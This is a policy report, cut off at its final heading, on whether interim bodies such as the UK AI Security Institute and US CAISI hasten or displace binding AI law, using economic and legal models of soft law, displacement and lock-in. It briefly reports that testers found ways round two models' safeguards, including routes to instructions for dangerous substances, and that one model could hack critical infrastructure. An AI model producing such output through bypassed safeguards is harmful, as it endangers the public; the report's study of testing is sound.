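# Interim institutions before binding AI regulation: do they speed up the law or replace it?

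## What interim institutions are, and how to tell whether they helped

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science ministry, tests advanced AI models before their developers release them, but it has no power to stop a release. Members of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, debated the effects of this limit in June 2026, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI had tested two models, Mythos and Fable, before the American company Anthropic launched them. One member said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards, including some that could produce instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The member wanted a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch. The minister replied that existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with the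 risks. By then the models were already offline because the US government had ordered it, and another member said that it had used existing legislation to do so.

AISI may be the first stage of a British regulator or a substitute for one. The same uncertainty applies to many older bodies. Committees, study groups and voluntary schemes often preceded binding laws on medicines, personal data, nuclear power, telecommunications and genetic research.

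In this report, an interim institution is a body that advises, analyses, tests or sets voluntary standards in a field where people expect or demand binding law but none exists yet. "Interim" describes the state of the law rather than the body's own plans. Many such bodies have no end date, and their founders may never have meant a regulator to follow.

### Soft law, binding oversight and statutory footing

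Interim institutions mostly produce soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and pledges that set expectations but that no court will enforce as law. Soft law can still change behaviour. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI across borders, notes that informal norms can carry force and be adopted even while negotiations over a stricter regime stall. Binding oversight means rules that rest on a statute or treaty, with an authority that can compel information, refuse permission or impose penalties. The US government had something of this sort available in June 2026, but AISI did not.

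A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature fixes its existence, duties and powers. Those powers need not include power over companies. Radmore's *Government responds on governance of AI* reported that the British government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. An act could do that by guaranteeing the institute a budget and a remit, while leaving every developer free to refuse a test. Compulsory testing would be a further step, which ministers have left open, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

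When a body has no basis in statute, the government of the day can reshape it without asking the legislature. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out the duties of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

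### Four kinds of body

Some interim institutions advise governments on what rules to write. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018, did this before the EU's AI Act.

Others analyse evidence and leave the rules to politicians. One such group produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A member of the Lords, in a debate on Westminster Brief, described it as a group of 100 experts from 30 countries, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A UN scientific panel on AI has a similar task. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose motto is to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

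A third job is to test products with their developers' consent. AISI gets early access to models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026.

Some bodies set voluntary standards or help industry set them. CAISI does this within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. Its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows an executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in September 2026, as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

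Interim institutions rarely do only one job. CAISI both runs tests and works on standards. The OECD's policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists AISI as an advisory body, although the institute mostly does testing. The distinction between testing and advising matters mainly because it affects what a later regulator could inherit. A testing body could pass on equipment, methods and trained staff, while an advisory group may leave only a document, though a legislature can copy that very quickly.

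### The first wave of AI safety institutes

The safety institutes are the nearest thing in AI to a family of interim institutions. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies three: the British and American institutes, which their governments announced in November 2023, and the Japanese one, which followed in February 2024. All three were technical bodies inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They did research, worked on standards and brought governments and companies together, and most of this work centred on testing.

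They were otherwise quite unequal. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. The American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and Japan's had said it would do no research and development of its own. By October 2024, only the British institute had published significant work on actual evaluations. The EU's AI Office opened at about the same time and did many of the same things, but it was a regulator with a law to enforce.

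Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes' lack of power was partly a strength, because it kept them small and quick and spared them political fights over an economically important industry. They also suggested that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refused might face stronger enforcement. If so, companies consent partly because they expect a law that does not exist yet, and a testing body loses some leverage once they stop expecting one.

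Britain has since renamed its institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in early 2025. Later that year CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute. The international network that the institutes formed in 2024 has also dropped "safety" from its name. It now has ten members and is called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, describes these changes as a common drift away from checking for catastrophic risk before release, though it acknowledges that each had its own cause.

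Testing did not decline as the names changed. In May 2026 the US signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, credits the British institute with a level of access that no other independent body has achieved, but calls the limits of such institutes structural.

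Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days and had no legal means of getting it back sooner.

CAISI's tasks include representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That would be an odd task for a regulator in waiting, and it suggests that an interim institution's formal duties can include resisting binding rules, at least those of other countries.

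### What would count as helping

Whether an interim body helped is too vague a question to answer on its own, but three measures make it easier: how long it takes from the body's creation until binding law is in force, how strict that law is compared with the interim standard, and what the body passes on to the regulator that follows it (carry-over).

The time between the founding of an interim institution and the passage of binding law is harder to measure than it looks, because both the start and end dates are debatable. AISI dates from November 2023, or from April 2023 if one counts the government taskforce that became it. Those seven months hardly matter, but in other cases the choice of date matters a great deal. *International AI Institutions* quotes a critic, Roberts, who points out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the IPCC. If one counts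 from those assessments, any later climate law would seem to have taken almost two decades longer.

The end date is also hard to fix, because a law may exist long before it can be enforced. The EU's AI Act formally entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, and two years later Sandle wrote that it had come into force the previous day. The most useful end date is probably the day an authority can first act against a firm under the rule in question. AISI is three years old and has no binding law behind it so far, but this doesn't show that one will never come.

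To judge whether a law is stricter than the voluntary standard before it, we have to compare what the law requires with what developers were already doing. Suppose developers voluntarily submit every new model for testing before release. A statute that only required them to publish a safety plan would be binding but less strict than their existing practice, while one that required the test and let a regulator refuse permission to release the model would be stricter. A voluntary standard also covers only the firms that volunteer, so a law that is looser for those firms can still be stricter for the industry as a whole because it binds the other firms too.

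Voluntary standards also differ in practice from what they are on paper. Leading developers customarily let AISI test their models early, but Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released that model without submitting it. Comparing a future law with the custom as its supporters describe it, rather than as developers practise it, will make the law look weaker than it is.

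Carry-over covers standards, staff, data and structure. It is the easiest of the measures to document, since a historian can check a statute for clauses from an earlier code of practice, or trace employees from one organisation to the next. A regulator might also inherit tools such as Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri note is already used by several other national institutes and independent evaluators. But carry-over provides little evidence about timing, and weak rules can carry over into law as easily as strong ones.

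So the measures can give different results. If a committee's modest code becomes a modest statute within two years, the law came quickly and kept nearly all of the code, but someone who wanted a licensing system will still consider the outcome a failure.

### Why cause is hard to show

Suppose a government creates a voluntary testing body, and a binding law comes into force five years later. If the law would otherwise have taken eight years, because nobody in government understood the technology well enough to draft a bill, the body sped it up by three years. If the law would otherwise have taken three years, but voluntary testing made it look as if someone was already dealing with the problem, the body delayed it by two years.

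T₁ is the number of years a law takes to arrive with the interim body in place, and T₀ is the number it would have taken without the body. The body's effect is T₀ − T₁, which is positive if the body hastened the law and negative if it delayed it. Suppose the law took five years. The effect is +3 if T₀ is 8 and −2 if T₀ is 3, but nobody can observe T₀. Delay is a form of displacement, in which voluntary or interim measures reduce the demand for law, so that the law comes later, weaker or never.

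One can try to estimate T₀ from a similar country that had no such body. This is getting difficult in AI because the British process influenced all the first-wave institutes, and governments elsewhere then adopted the model. Each year there are fewer countries left to compare, and they are less similar.

What officials said at the time is another source of evidence. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Sandle that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer sufficed to protect the public. This is weak evidence of displacement. Narayan seems to be using the scheme as a reason to wait, but a government that did not want a law could have found another reason. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records a minister giving a different one in July 2025. When asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister answered that most AI systems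 should be regulated at the point of use.

Governments tend to create interim institutions when a law is already likely, so a law that follows may result from the same public alarm that produced the institution, rather than from the institution's work. In Britain, a ministerial answer on the UK Parliament website repeats a promise, first made in the King's Speech of July 2024, both to place binding requirements on the few companies building the most powerful models and to strengthen AISI. Had the law followed promptly, AISI would have looked like a successful forerunner. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, notes that Parliament had passed no such law by early 2026.

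The bias can also work in the opposite direction. A government that has no intention of legislating may appoint a committee to be seen doing something, in which case the committee did not cause the long wait that follows. Separating these cases requires knowing why each body was created. Araujo and colleagues explicitly left that question aside for the safety institutes, which is reasonable in a descriptive study.

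The sample also overrepresents bodies that people remember. Writers on regulation still discuss Britain's voluntary drug safety committee of the 1960s, in part because a medicines statute came after it. Historians are unlikely to write about a panel that dissolved without result. *International AI Institutions* counts thirty-five examples that people commonly invoke when they design new bodies for AI, and people looking for a model will naturally look among organisations that lasted.

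Counting only the interim bodies that were followed by binding law can make the average wait look much shorter than it is. Suppose law follows three of five bodies after three, five and seven years, but has not followed the other two after fifteen. The average wait is five years for the first three and at least nine for all five.

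## The view that interim bodies bring binding rules closer

On this view, laws on new technologies arrive late mainly for practical reasons. Legislators may be willing to act, but they don't understand the technology well and have little evidence about its risks. Nobody has written rules they could adopt, and no agency is ready to enforce them. An interim institution can start filling these gaps before there is a bill.

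Much of the theory comes from the study of treaties. In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal asked why governments often choose soft law over binding agreements. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise their answer. Law is hard to the extent that it is precise, binds the parties and gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it is difficult to negotiate, especially when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, a national parliament might refuse to ratify, or some countries would gain much more than others. Soft law is easier to agree on and revise.

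Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, argue that cooperation usually grows through "way stations", such as non-binding declarations and agreements among a few countries. These let governments commit only as far as they can while uncertain, and give them a chance to learn enough to commit further. A vague framework treaty can become more precise, a small agreement can gain members, and a non-binding text can become binding. Interim institutions matter mostly for the third route.

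Abbott and Snidal wrote in their 2000 article that soft law is often "preferable on its own terms", so some soft law is an end point rather than a step towards binding rules.

The Carnegie Endowment (2000), an American think tank, reported early findings that seem to support this view. In its case studies, soft law supplemented binding law, and few soft agreements stood entirely alone. But much of that soft law filled gaps in existing treaties. Evidence that voluntary AI testing will lead to a statute would have to come from cases where soft law came first and binding law followed.

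The theory also fits domestic law less well than treaties. A country can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, so negotiators have to move at a pace that reluctant governments will accept. A parliament has less need of an interim body because it can bind reluctant companies by majority vote.

### Expertise

A government that cannot check technical claims has to rely on the companies that make them. Stix (2021) warns in *Foundations for the future* that these companies can then shape the rules, perhaps in their own interest, because policymakers have no other source on what the technology can do. She proposes giving new AI institutions their own computing power, data and testing facilities, along with staff who can use them. Outside panels can add knowledge, but the institutions still need staff who know what to ask them.

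Stix also wants founders to decide an institution's purpose and its geography, meaning its members and jurisdiction. An institution might coordinate other bodies' work, analyse the field, develop policy proposals or investigate whether companies and governments follow the rules. She suggests that a body that develops policy may need a mandate that outlasts election cycles and enough political standing for governments to act on its proposals.

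Stix argues for doing this early because institutions are hard to change once they exist, and because governments facing a surprise tend to use what they already have, which is quicker than building something new. The first AI institutions will therefore "constrain" or "catalyse" whatever comes later. Only the catalysing effect supports the view in this section. Stix makes a good case for careful early design, but she doesn't claim that an early institution will make a law arrive sooner.

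Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, are more confident that interim bodies would speed up the law. They report that even California's legislators lacked people who understood both the technology and the law, which led to confusion, overreach and duplicated work. If so, lending legislators people with that expertise should save time.

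But governments don't always use the expertise they have. AISI's findings on Mythos and Fable did not persuade the British minister that a new law was needed, so ignorance doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle there. Stix herself observes that an analytical body's influence depends on whether anyone has to act on its work. She also mentions that several governments tried to appoint commissioners for future generations and most soon gave up.

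So the premise holds best where a legislature has already decided to act but doesn't know how. Better technical advice may change little if the legislature hasn't made that decision.

### Evidence

The drafters of a law must decide which systems it covers, what counts as a dangerous result and how much a test may reasonably cost. Testing and reporting can supply at least some of the answers, and in Abbott and Snidal's terms they reduce the uncertainty that keeps governments from committing themselves.

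Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, apply this to international AI governance. Writing after expert workshops in mid-2023, they complained that there was no comprehensive register of AI incidents. They thought such gaps left governments without the information to manage AI's effects and would complicate a later move to hard law. Their preferred scheme has five parts, including an observatory to collect and assess evidence. Only one part, a body with limited enforcement powers, would need a treaty. The others could start immediately, and governments could build on them if they ever agreed on a treaty.

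However, companies can withdraw evidence that they supply voluntarily. Stix distinguishes an investigator that depends on the goodwill of those it investigates from one with a legal power to demand documents. AISI depends on goodwill, as its loss of access in September 2026 showed. Voluntary evidence may also be skewed, because the firms with the most to hide have the least reason to provide it. People drafting a law could therefore know very little about the developers it most needs to cover, even if they know a lot about cooperative ones.

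Even complete evidence settles only disputes about facts. Shaffer and Pollack complain that legal scholars too often model cooperation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the parties agree on the best outcome and fear only that someone will cheat. Monitoring helps with cheating, but governments often disagree about which deal to make, because different terms favour different countries.

Suppose two countries would each gain 5 from using the same test for AI models, but whichever country switched to the other's test would lose 3 of that gain. If both use the first country's test, the first gains 5 and the second gains 2. If both use the second country's test, the gains are reversed. Both governments want a deal, because neither gains anything without a common test. Better measurement could confirm these numbers, but the governments would still have to choose whose test to use.

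Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to build on each other mainly where powerful states agree. Where those states disagree, they may use soft law to weaken hard law they dislike, as in the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. An interim body's evidence should therefore speed up a law more when the parties are unsure what to do than when they have settled, conflicting aims.

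### A text for the drafters

Interim institutions can also write rules before anyone has the power to enforce them. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, points out that most technical standards are voluntary, but policymakers can make them binding by referring to them in regulation. The statute can then be fairly short, because the standard already contains the technical detail.

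One candidate to write that detail is the main international committee on AI standards, which belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. By August 2024 it had published 31 AI standards and had 35 more in development. But it works slowly and normally revises a standard only every five years. Its members are mostly general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI, so they depend on advice from their national industries.

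Fort thinks that AI safety institutes could do part of this work better. They have technical staff and the standing of government bodies, they already cooperate across borders, and they can bring domestic companies and researchers together. She considers three settings:

- The institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU, could set standards among themselves. They are similar enough to agree quickly on safety thresholds, though countries outside the group might reject the result.
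- The United States and China could negotiate basic procedures, such as plans for responding to incidents, which might also build some trust between them.
- The institutes could advise their national representatives on the existing international committee. That would be the easiest to arrange and would include the most countries, but it would keep the committee's slow pace.

Fort hopes other countries will copy the first group's standards, especially if the group's members make them binding at home. She also says most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff, and that both depend on political will. This limits what the argument can prove, because if a government has to care about AI safety before its institute can write standards, it might have passed a law without the institute.

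Harris and Deb go further and propose prototyping a global licensing and registration system for AI. An independent body would work out the details and test them, so that the system would be ready whenever a country chose to make it law. This is probably the clearest example of the view in the AI literature, because the prototype would have no purpose without a later statute.

Supporters add that working procedures show industry what it can tolerate. A developer that has submitted its models for testing for three years cannot easily claim that testing is impossible, though it could reasonably argue that a binding test is different. Anthropic's launch of Mythos and Fable after AISI's tests shows that developers can tolerate a test they are free to ignore, but it is little evidence of how burdensome they would find a test that could stop a launch.

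Drafting may also become harder once everyone expects the text to become law. Shaffer and Pollack argue that when governments use rival sets of rules against each other, even soft-law forums can become places for strategic bargaining and lose much of the open exchange that made them useful. Companies have similar reasons to bargain over a voluntary code if they think a legislature will copy it.

### Staff who are ready on the first day

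A new regulator needs inspectors, working methods and contacts inside the firms it regulates. If an interim institution already has them, the regulator can start work when the law takes effect.

Harris and Deb proposed an Interim International AI Institution with 50 to 60 experts working full-time in one place. Philanthropists would fund its first three years, which would cost tens of millions of dollars. UN officials had told Harris and Deb that a small team would grow into a full UN AI office by the end of 2025, but the two considered that far too slow. Their institution would coordinate standards bodies, help legislators anywhere in the world write AI laws, and keep a record of its successes and failures for whatever replaced it. The UN could take it over after three years or sooner. They called it "interim" because they thought such a body would eventually need a democratic mandate.

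Their main precedent is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the American media owner, promised to UN causes in 1997, when the US government was withholding more than that in membership dues. The gift led to a foundation that still raises money for UN programmes, and UN officials help decide how the money is used. But Turner was supporting an organisation that already had member states and a founding treaty. His gift shows that private money can keep an international body working, but it is much weaker evidence on whether private money can create one that governments will later accept.

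Harris and Deb acknowledge that philanthropic wealth is never apolitical and want checks on the funders' power. Deb was himself a managing director at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Harris and Deb also admit that many countries are reluctant to restrain themselves before others do, and see this as a reason to have a coordinating body. Such a body could make it easier for countries to act together, though it could not guarantee to any of them that the others would follow.

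Timing is a simpler problem. The AI Act entered into force six years after the EU appointed its expert group on AI. A body with three years of funding would have closed long before then. Trained staff help a regulator only if somebody keeps paying them until the regulator exists. People who have spent years winning companies' cooperation also may not make strict inspectors.

### What the cases should show if the view is right

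The view implies that the interim body made the law arrive sooner (T₁ is smaller than T₀), though the cases can show this only indirectly. If the view is right, countries with an interim body should legislate earlier than similar countries without one. Laws should tend to follow soon after the body resolves a specific doubt, for example by showing that a test works. The gap between passing a law and first enforcing it should also be short, because the staff and methods are already in place. This gap is the easiest of the three signs to check, because both dates are usually on record.

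A long wait for binding rules does not refute the view, but supporters shouldn't be able to explain away every delay. Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, as a non-binding instrument that came before treaties. The two covenants that put its rights into treaty form took effect in 1976. After 28 years, it is fair to ask for evidence, such as drafting records, that the covenants' negotiators relied on the declaration.

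If this view is right, a law should require at least as much as the voluntary standard did, because drafters start from what firms have already managed. It should require more wherever the interim body recorded refusals or missing information. A statute that requires less than developers already do would be evidence against the view.

If this view is right, much of the interim body's work should carry over into the binding regime, including things that the new regulator uses. If a legislature instead started from scratch after a disaster, or copied a foreign statute and ignored its own experts, that would be strong evidence that the interim body made little difference. But finding that much of the work carried over is weak evidence on its own, because people who think that interim bodies entrench weak rules expect it too.

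## The view that interim bodies entrench weak rules

Interim institutions can also hinder a strong law. People who see a government testing AI models may stop asking for a law, an effect called displacement. Firms and officials who have invested in the first standard may then defend it against a better one. This is lock-in, where an early rule persists, whatever its merit, because it has become hard to change. The standard they defend may also be weak from the start, because a body that needs companies' consent may avoid asking for much.

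Critics of AI ethics codes have made the first of these complaints for years. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes one of them, Wagner, who thought the ethics debate had become "increasingly focussed on private companies avoiding regulation". Survey experiments can test whether voters respond to voluntary action in this way, and economists have worked out when it would be rational for them to do so.

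### How a voluntary offer can stop a law

Companies are sometimes open about the tactic. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote a technical director from the American appliance makers' association who thought an industry could avoid regulation only by moving "faster than the government". Their model, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000, is about pollution, but they expected the logic to apply more widely.

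The model has three stages. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. The people who buy the product and suffer from the pollution then see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise to push for a law. Organising takes a lot of work, because they have to learn what the pollution does to them, find out which remedies would work and agree on a strategy. If they organise, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. In the last stage, the firms produce and sell under whatever controls now apply.

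The firms reason backwards from the second stage. Let B be the benefit of the law to the public, V the benefit of the voluntary measures and C the cost of organising. The public organises only if B − V is greater than C. The firms can therefore stop the law by offering voluntary measures worth B − C, and they have no reason to offer more.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and organising for it would cost 30. If firms adopt a voluntary measure worth 70, the law would add only 30, which is no more than the cost of organising, so nobody organises and the law never passes. If organising cost more than 100, the firms would not need to offer anything to avoid the law.

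Now suppose an interim body publishes evidence that campaigners can use, and the cost of organising falls to 10. The firms must then offer 90 to prevent a law. If that is more than they are willing to pay to avoid a political fight, they will stop volunteering cuts and risk legislation. So the same body can either raise the voluntary standard or help to bring about the law. But Maxwell and colleagues assume that the public judges the voluntary cuts accurately. If the body's approval makes a measure worth 40 look worth 70, the firms can stop the law with a much smaller offer.

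Each firm would prefer its competitors to make the sacrifice, so firms can stop a law in more situations if they coordinate than if they act separately. An interim body that gathers a whole industry around one code makes coordination easier, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 may do the same.

The model assumes that voluntary cuts are irreversible, for instance because firms build them into their factories. Maxwell and colleagues point out that a measure firms could undo would have no strategic effect. The assumption of irreversibility fits AI badly, because a developer can stop submitting models for testing whenever it likes. A well-informed public shouldn't give up a law in return for such a reversible commitment, so displacement in AI probably requires people to trust voluntary promises more than they should.

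### The evidence from toxic releases

A 1986 US law required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred chemicals. Maxwell and colleagues used the reports to track releases of seventeen toxic chemicals in each state from 1987 to 1992. No regulation limited these releases at the time, yet they fell by 40%.

To measure the threat of regulation, the economists counted the members of two conservation groups in each state. States with more members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, after allowing for income, population and the possibility that pollution affects membership. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5% of the average. Rates fell in almost every state, but not in Montana, where a copper company had dominated politics for decades and the economists suspect that organising was still too expensive.

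A voluntary federal programme seems to have had some effect too. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked firms to halve their releases of these seventeen chemicals by 1995. It offered good publicity and some technical help, and there were no penalties. Releases of the seventeen fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals that firms had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that firms may have read the programme as a sign that federal regulation was getting closer.

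This is fairly good evidence that firms do more voluntarily when a law looks more likely. The study tracked releases, not legislation, so it provides little evidence on whether voluntary action then stops the law. It also can't show how much of the fall came from publishing the figures, since nobody collected them before 1987. The disclosure that made organising easier was compulsory, so a testing body that can publish only what developers agree to disclose may not make it nearly as easy.

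### Whether the public loses

The main reply to the entrenchment view comes from the same model. Maxwell and colleagues show that when voluntary measures stop a law, firms and the public can both end up better off than they would have been under the law. The firms must gain, or they wouldn't volunteer. In the illustration the public breaks even, because the voluntary measure gives it 70 and the law would give it 100 but cost 30 to win.

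In the full model the public gains as well. If the public fought, it would start from the cuts the firms had already made and end up with more in total than if they had made none. Suppose it could now get 104 instead of 100. The firms would have to offer 74 to prevent a campaign, 4 more than the public could have gained by fighting firms that had made no cuts. This result holds as long as one side's lobbying doesn't much change how effective the other side's lobbying is.

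A stricter law would not necessarily have been better than the voluntary code, because campaigning for it would have had a cost. But Maxwell and colleagues find that the law lobbying would have produced is itself too weak, because the many people who suffer from pollution find it harder to share the work of lobbying than the few firms that cause it do. Voluntary measures can leave pollution even further from the best level.

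The reply is also weaker where a government can negotiate instead of legislating. According to *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, self-regulation improves welfare if the regulator can only impose mandatory rules, but reduces it if the regulator chooses a voluntary agreement. AI testing agreements are closer to the second case.

Sometimes there may be no law to displace. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests that governments may use weak voluntary agreements when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. In that case T₀, the wait for a law without the interim body, was already very long, and the agreement is a result of the delay, not its cause.

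### How long the delay lasts

Maxwell and colleagues' model explains why a law might not come, but it doesn't model timing. In Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2015), a firm can restrain itself, or a regulator can step in, at any moment. Both would prefer that the firm restrain itself, because regulation costs each of them extra. But if the regulator were certain to wait, the firm would do nothing, and if the firm were certain to act, the regulator would wait. The only stable outcome is for each side to act at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting.

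The firm's rate is r(s − q)/q and the regulator's is rc/k. The discount rate is r, s is what restraint is worth to the regulator, q is the regulator's extra cost of imposing it, c is the firm's cost of restraining itself, and k is the firm's extra cost if the regulator imposes restraint. The average wait is 1 divided by the sum of the two rates.

Suppose r is 5% a year, s is 10, q is 5, and c equals k. Each side then acts at a rate of 5% a year, so the average wait is ten years and is equally likely to end in regulation or self-restraint. If the firm had no credible way to restrain itself, the regulator would act at once. The firm gains from the delay, the regulator does no better than it would by acting immediately, and the people the rules would protect are worse off.

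If an interim body trains inspectors and develops tests so that q falls to 2, the firm's rate rises to 20% and the average wait falls to four years. But the chance that the wait ends in regulation falls from one half to one fifth. Better preparation, which supporters of interim bodies value, would bring restraint sooner but make binding rules less likely.

In Egorov and Harstad's game, a boycott by activists makes the firm more likely to give in if there is no regulator. In 1995, Shell gave up its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility, after sales at its German petrol stations had fallen by as much as 40%. If there is a regulator, the firm is no more likely to restrain itself during a boycott than before it, but the regulator is more likely to step in. Egorov and Harstad give the example of Nestlé, which made no credible voluntary change after years of boycotts over its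 marketing of infant formula, so governments eventually intervened. Displacement may therefore be fairly easy to reverse once people are angry enough.

The model assumes that self-restraint is permanent and serves activists as well as regulation does, so it can explain why rules come late but not why they are weak. Egorov and Harstad note in the 2017 version that their predictions fit the greater use of self-regulation in the United States and of public regulation in Europe, though the two regions differ in so many other ways that this is only weak support.

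Governments can also build delay into their own procedures. RSPB's *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), from a British bird conservation charity that campaigns for stronger rules, describes principles that the British government introduced in 2010. Departments could propose new regulation only after showing that alternatives such as voluntary schemes could not achieve the aim. Under such a rule, a partly successful voluntary scheme is an obstacle to a law, because the department must first prove that the scheme has failed.

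### Why the first standard might stay

A voluntary measure that stops a law this year needn't stop one permanently. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains how early choices can become harder to reverse. He uses the example of an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once there are fifty of each colour, drawing another red raises the chance only from 50% to about 50.5%. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a level nobody can predict, and the first few draws affect it most.

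Pierson borrows four reasons for this behaviour from the economist Brian Arthur, and all four could apply to an early AI test. A developer that has built its release process around the test would have to pay the set-up costs again for a new test. Its staff get better at the test with practice. The test becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, because they can then compare results. Firms that expect the test to become the norm will adopt it early, which helps make it the norm.

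Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to lock-in. A badly designed public body rarely has a competitor that can take away its customers, and it is often hard to tell which part of a policy has failed. Politicians have short time horizons, and most legislatures' rules favour the status quo. People in authority can also use their power to change the rules to their own advantage.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis think harmful lock-in should be rare. If people can see that another option would be more profitable in the long run, investors will back it, and if nobody could have known at the time, they see little point in calling the original choice inefficient. Pierson replies that investors can't patent a better public institution, so they have little reason to fund one. He also thinks even an unforeseeable mistake matters for explaining how a society ended up where it did.

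His reply seems right about institutions, but it doesn't show that weak rules have an advantage. The urn can fill with either colour, so a strict first standard might be just as hard to dislodge as a weak one. A voluntary code also lacks some of the protection that Pierson describes, since no legislature has to repeal it, and the legislature's rules instead protect the absence of a statute.

It may be too early for weak AI rules to have become locked in. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites counts of more than 600 soft-law programmes and 1,400 technical standards, and warns of lock-in as they compete for users. But with so many still competing, none has clearly won. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes, however, that the 2023 commitments survived when the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. They may have survived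 because cancelling them wasn't worth the effort. They also didn't stop California from passing SB 53, a state AI law that partly filled the gap in federal rules, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out.

### Depending on the companies

If early standards do last, it matters who influences them. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that independent AI evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. These companies hold the models, data and logs, so they largely control what outsiders can test and publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their labs with "employee-like" privileges, but tensions over publication have already emerged.

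Kalkar and colleagues worry about regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, use the term when industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. Capture can happen without corruption. Suppose testers want to see a model's training data but expect that if they ask, the company will refuse and might also reduce their other access. They may reasonably settle for testing the model without seeing the data. After a few years of such decisions, testing without the data becomes the standard.

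Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had a similar worry early on. Their *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access it had requested. When testers did get access, they could usually send prompts to a model but not examine its training data. Many evaluators said existing tests suited companies better than they suited regulators or the public.

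The AI Security Institute also provides a service to the firms it tests. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its security researchers aim to inform governments and help developers strengthen their systems. That help gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it may make the researchers reluctant to spoil the relationship. *Signals in the Noise* warns that close work with industry can reduce the appetite for tougher enforcement. If so, the officials who know most about the gaps in voluntary testing may be among the least willing to call for a law.

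Some evidence counts against this view. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from the American think tank CEPA, reports that AISI took less than a week to publish a warning that Claude Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure. However, Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release, so it had little reason to resent the warning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is better evidence that voluntary testing can change a product. But it is much harder to find out what the testers decided not to ask for.

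### What should happen to the law

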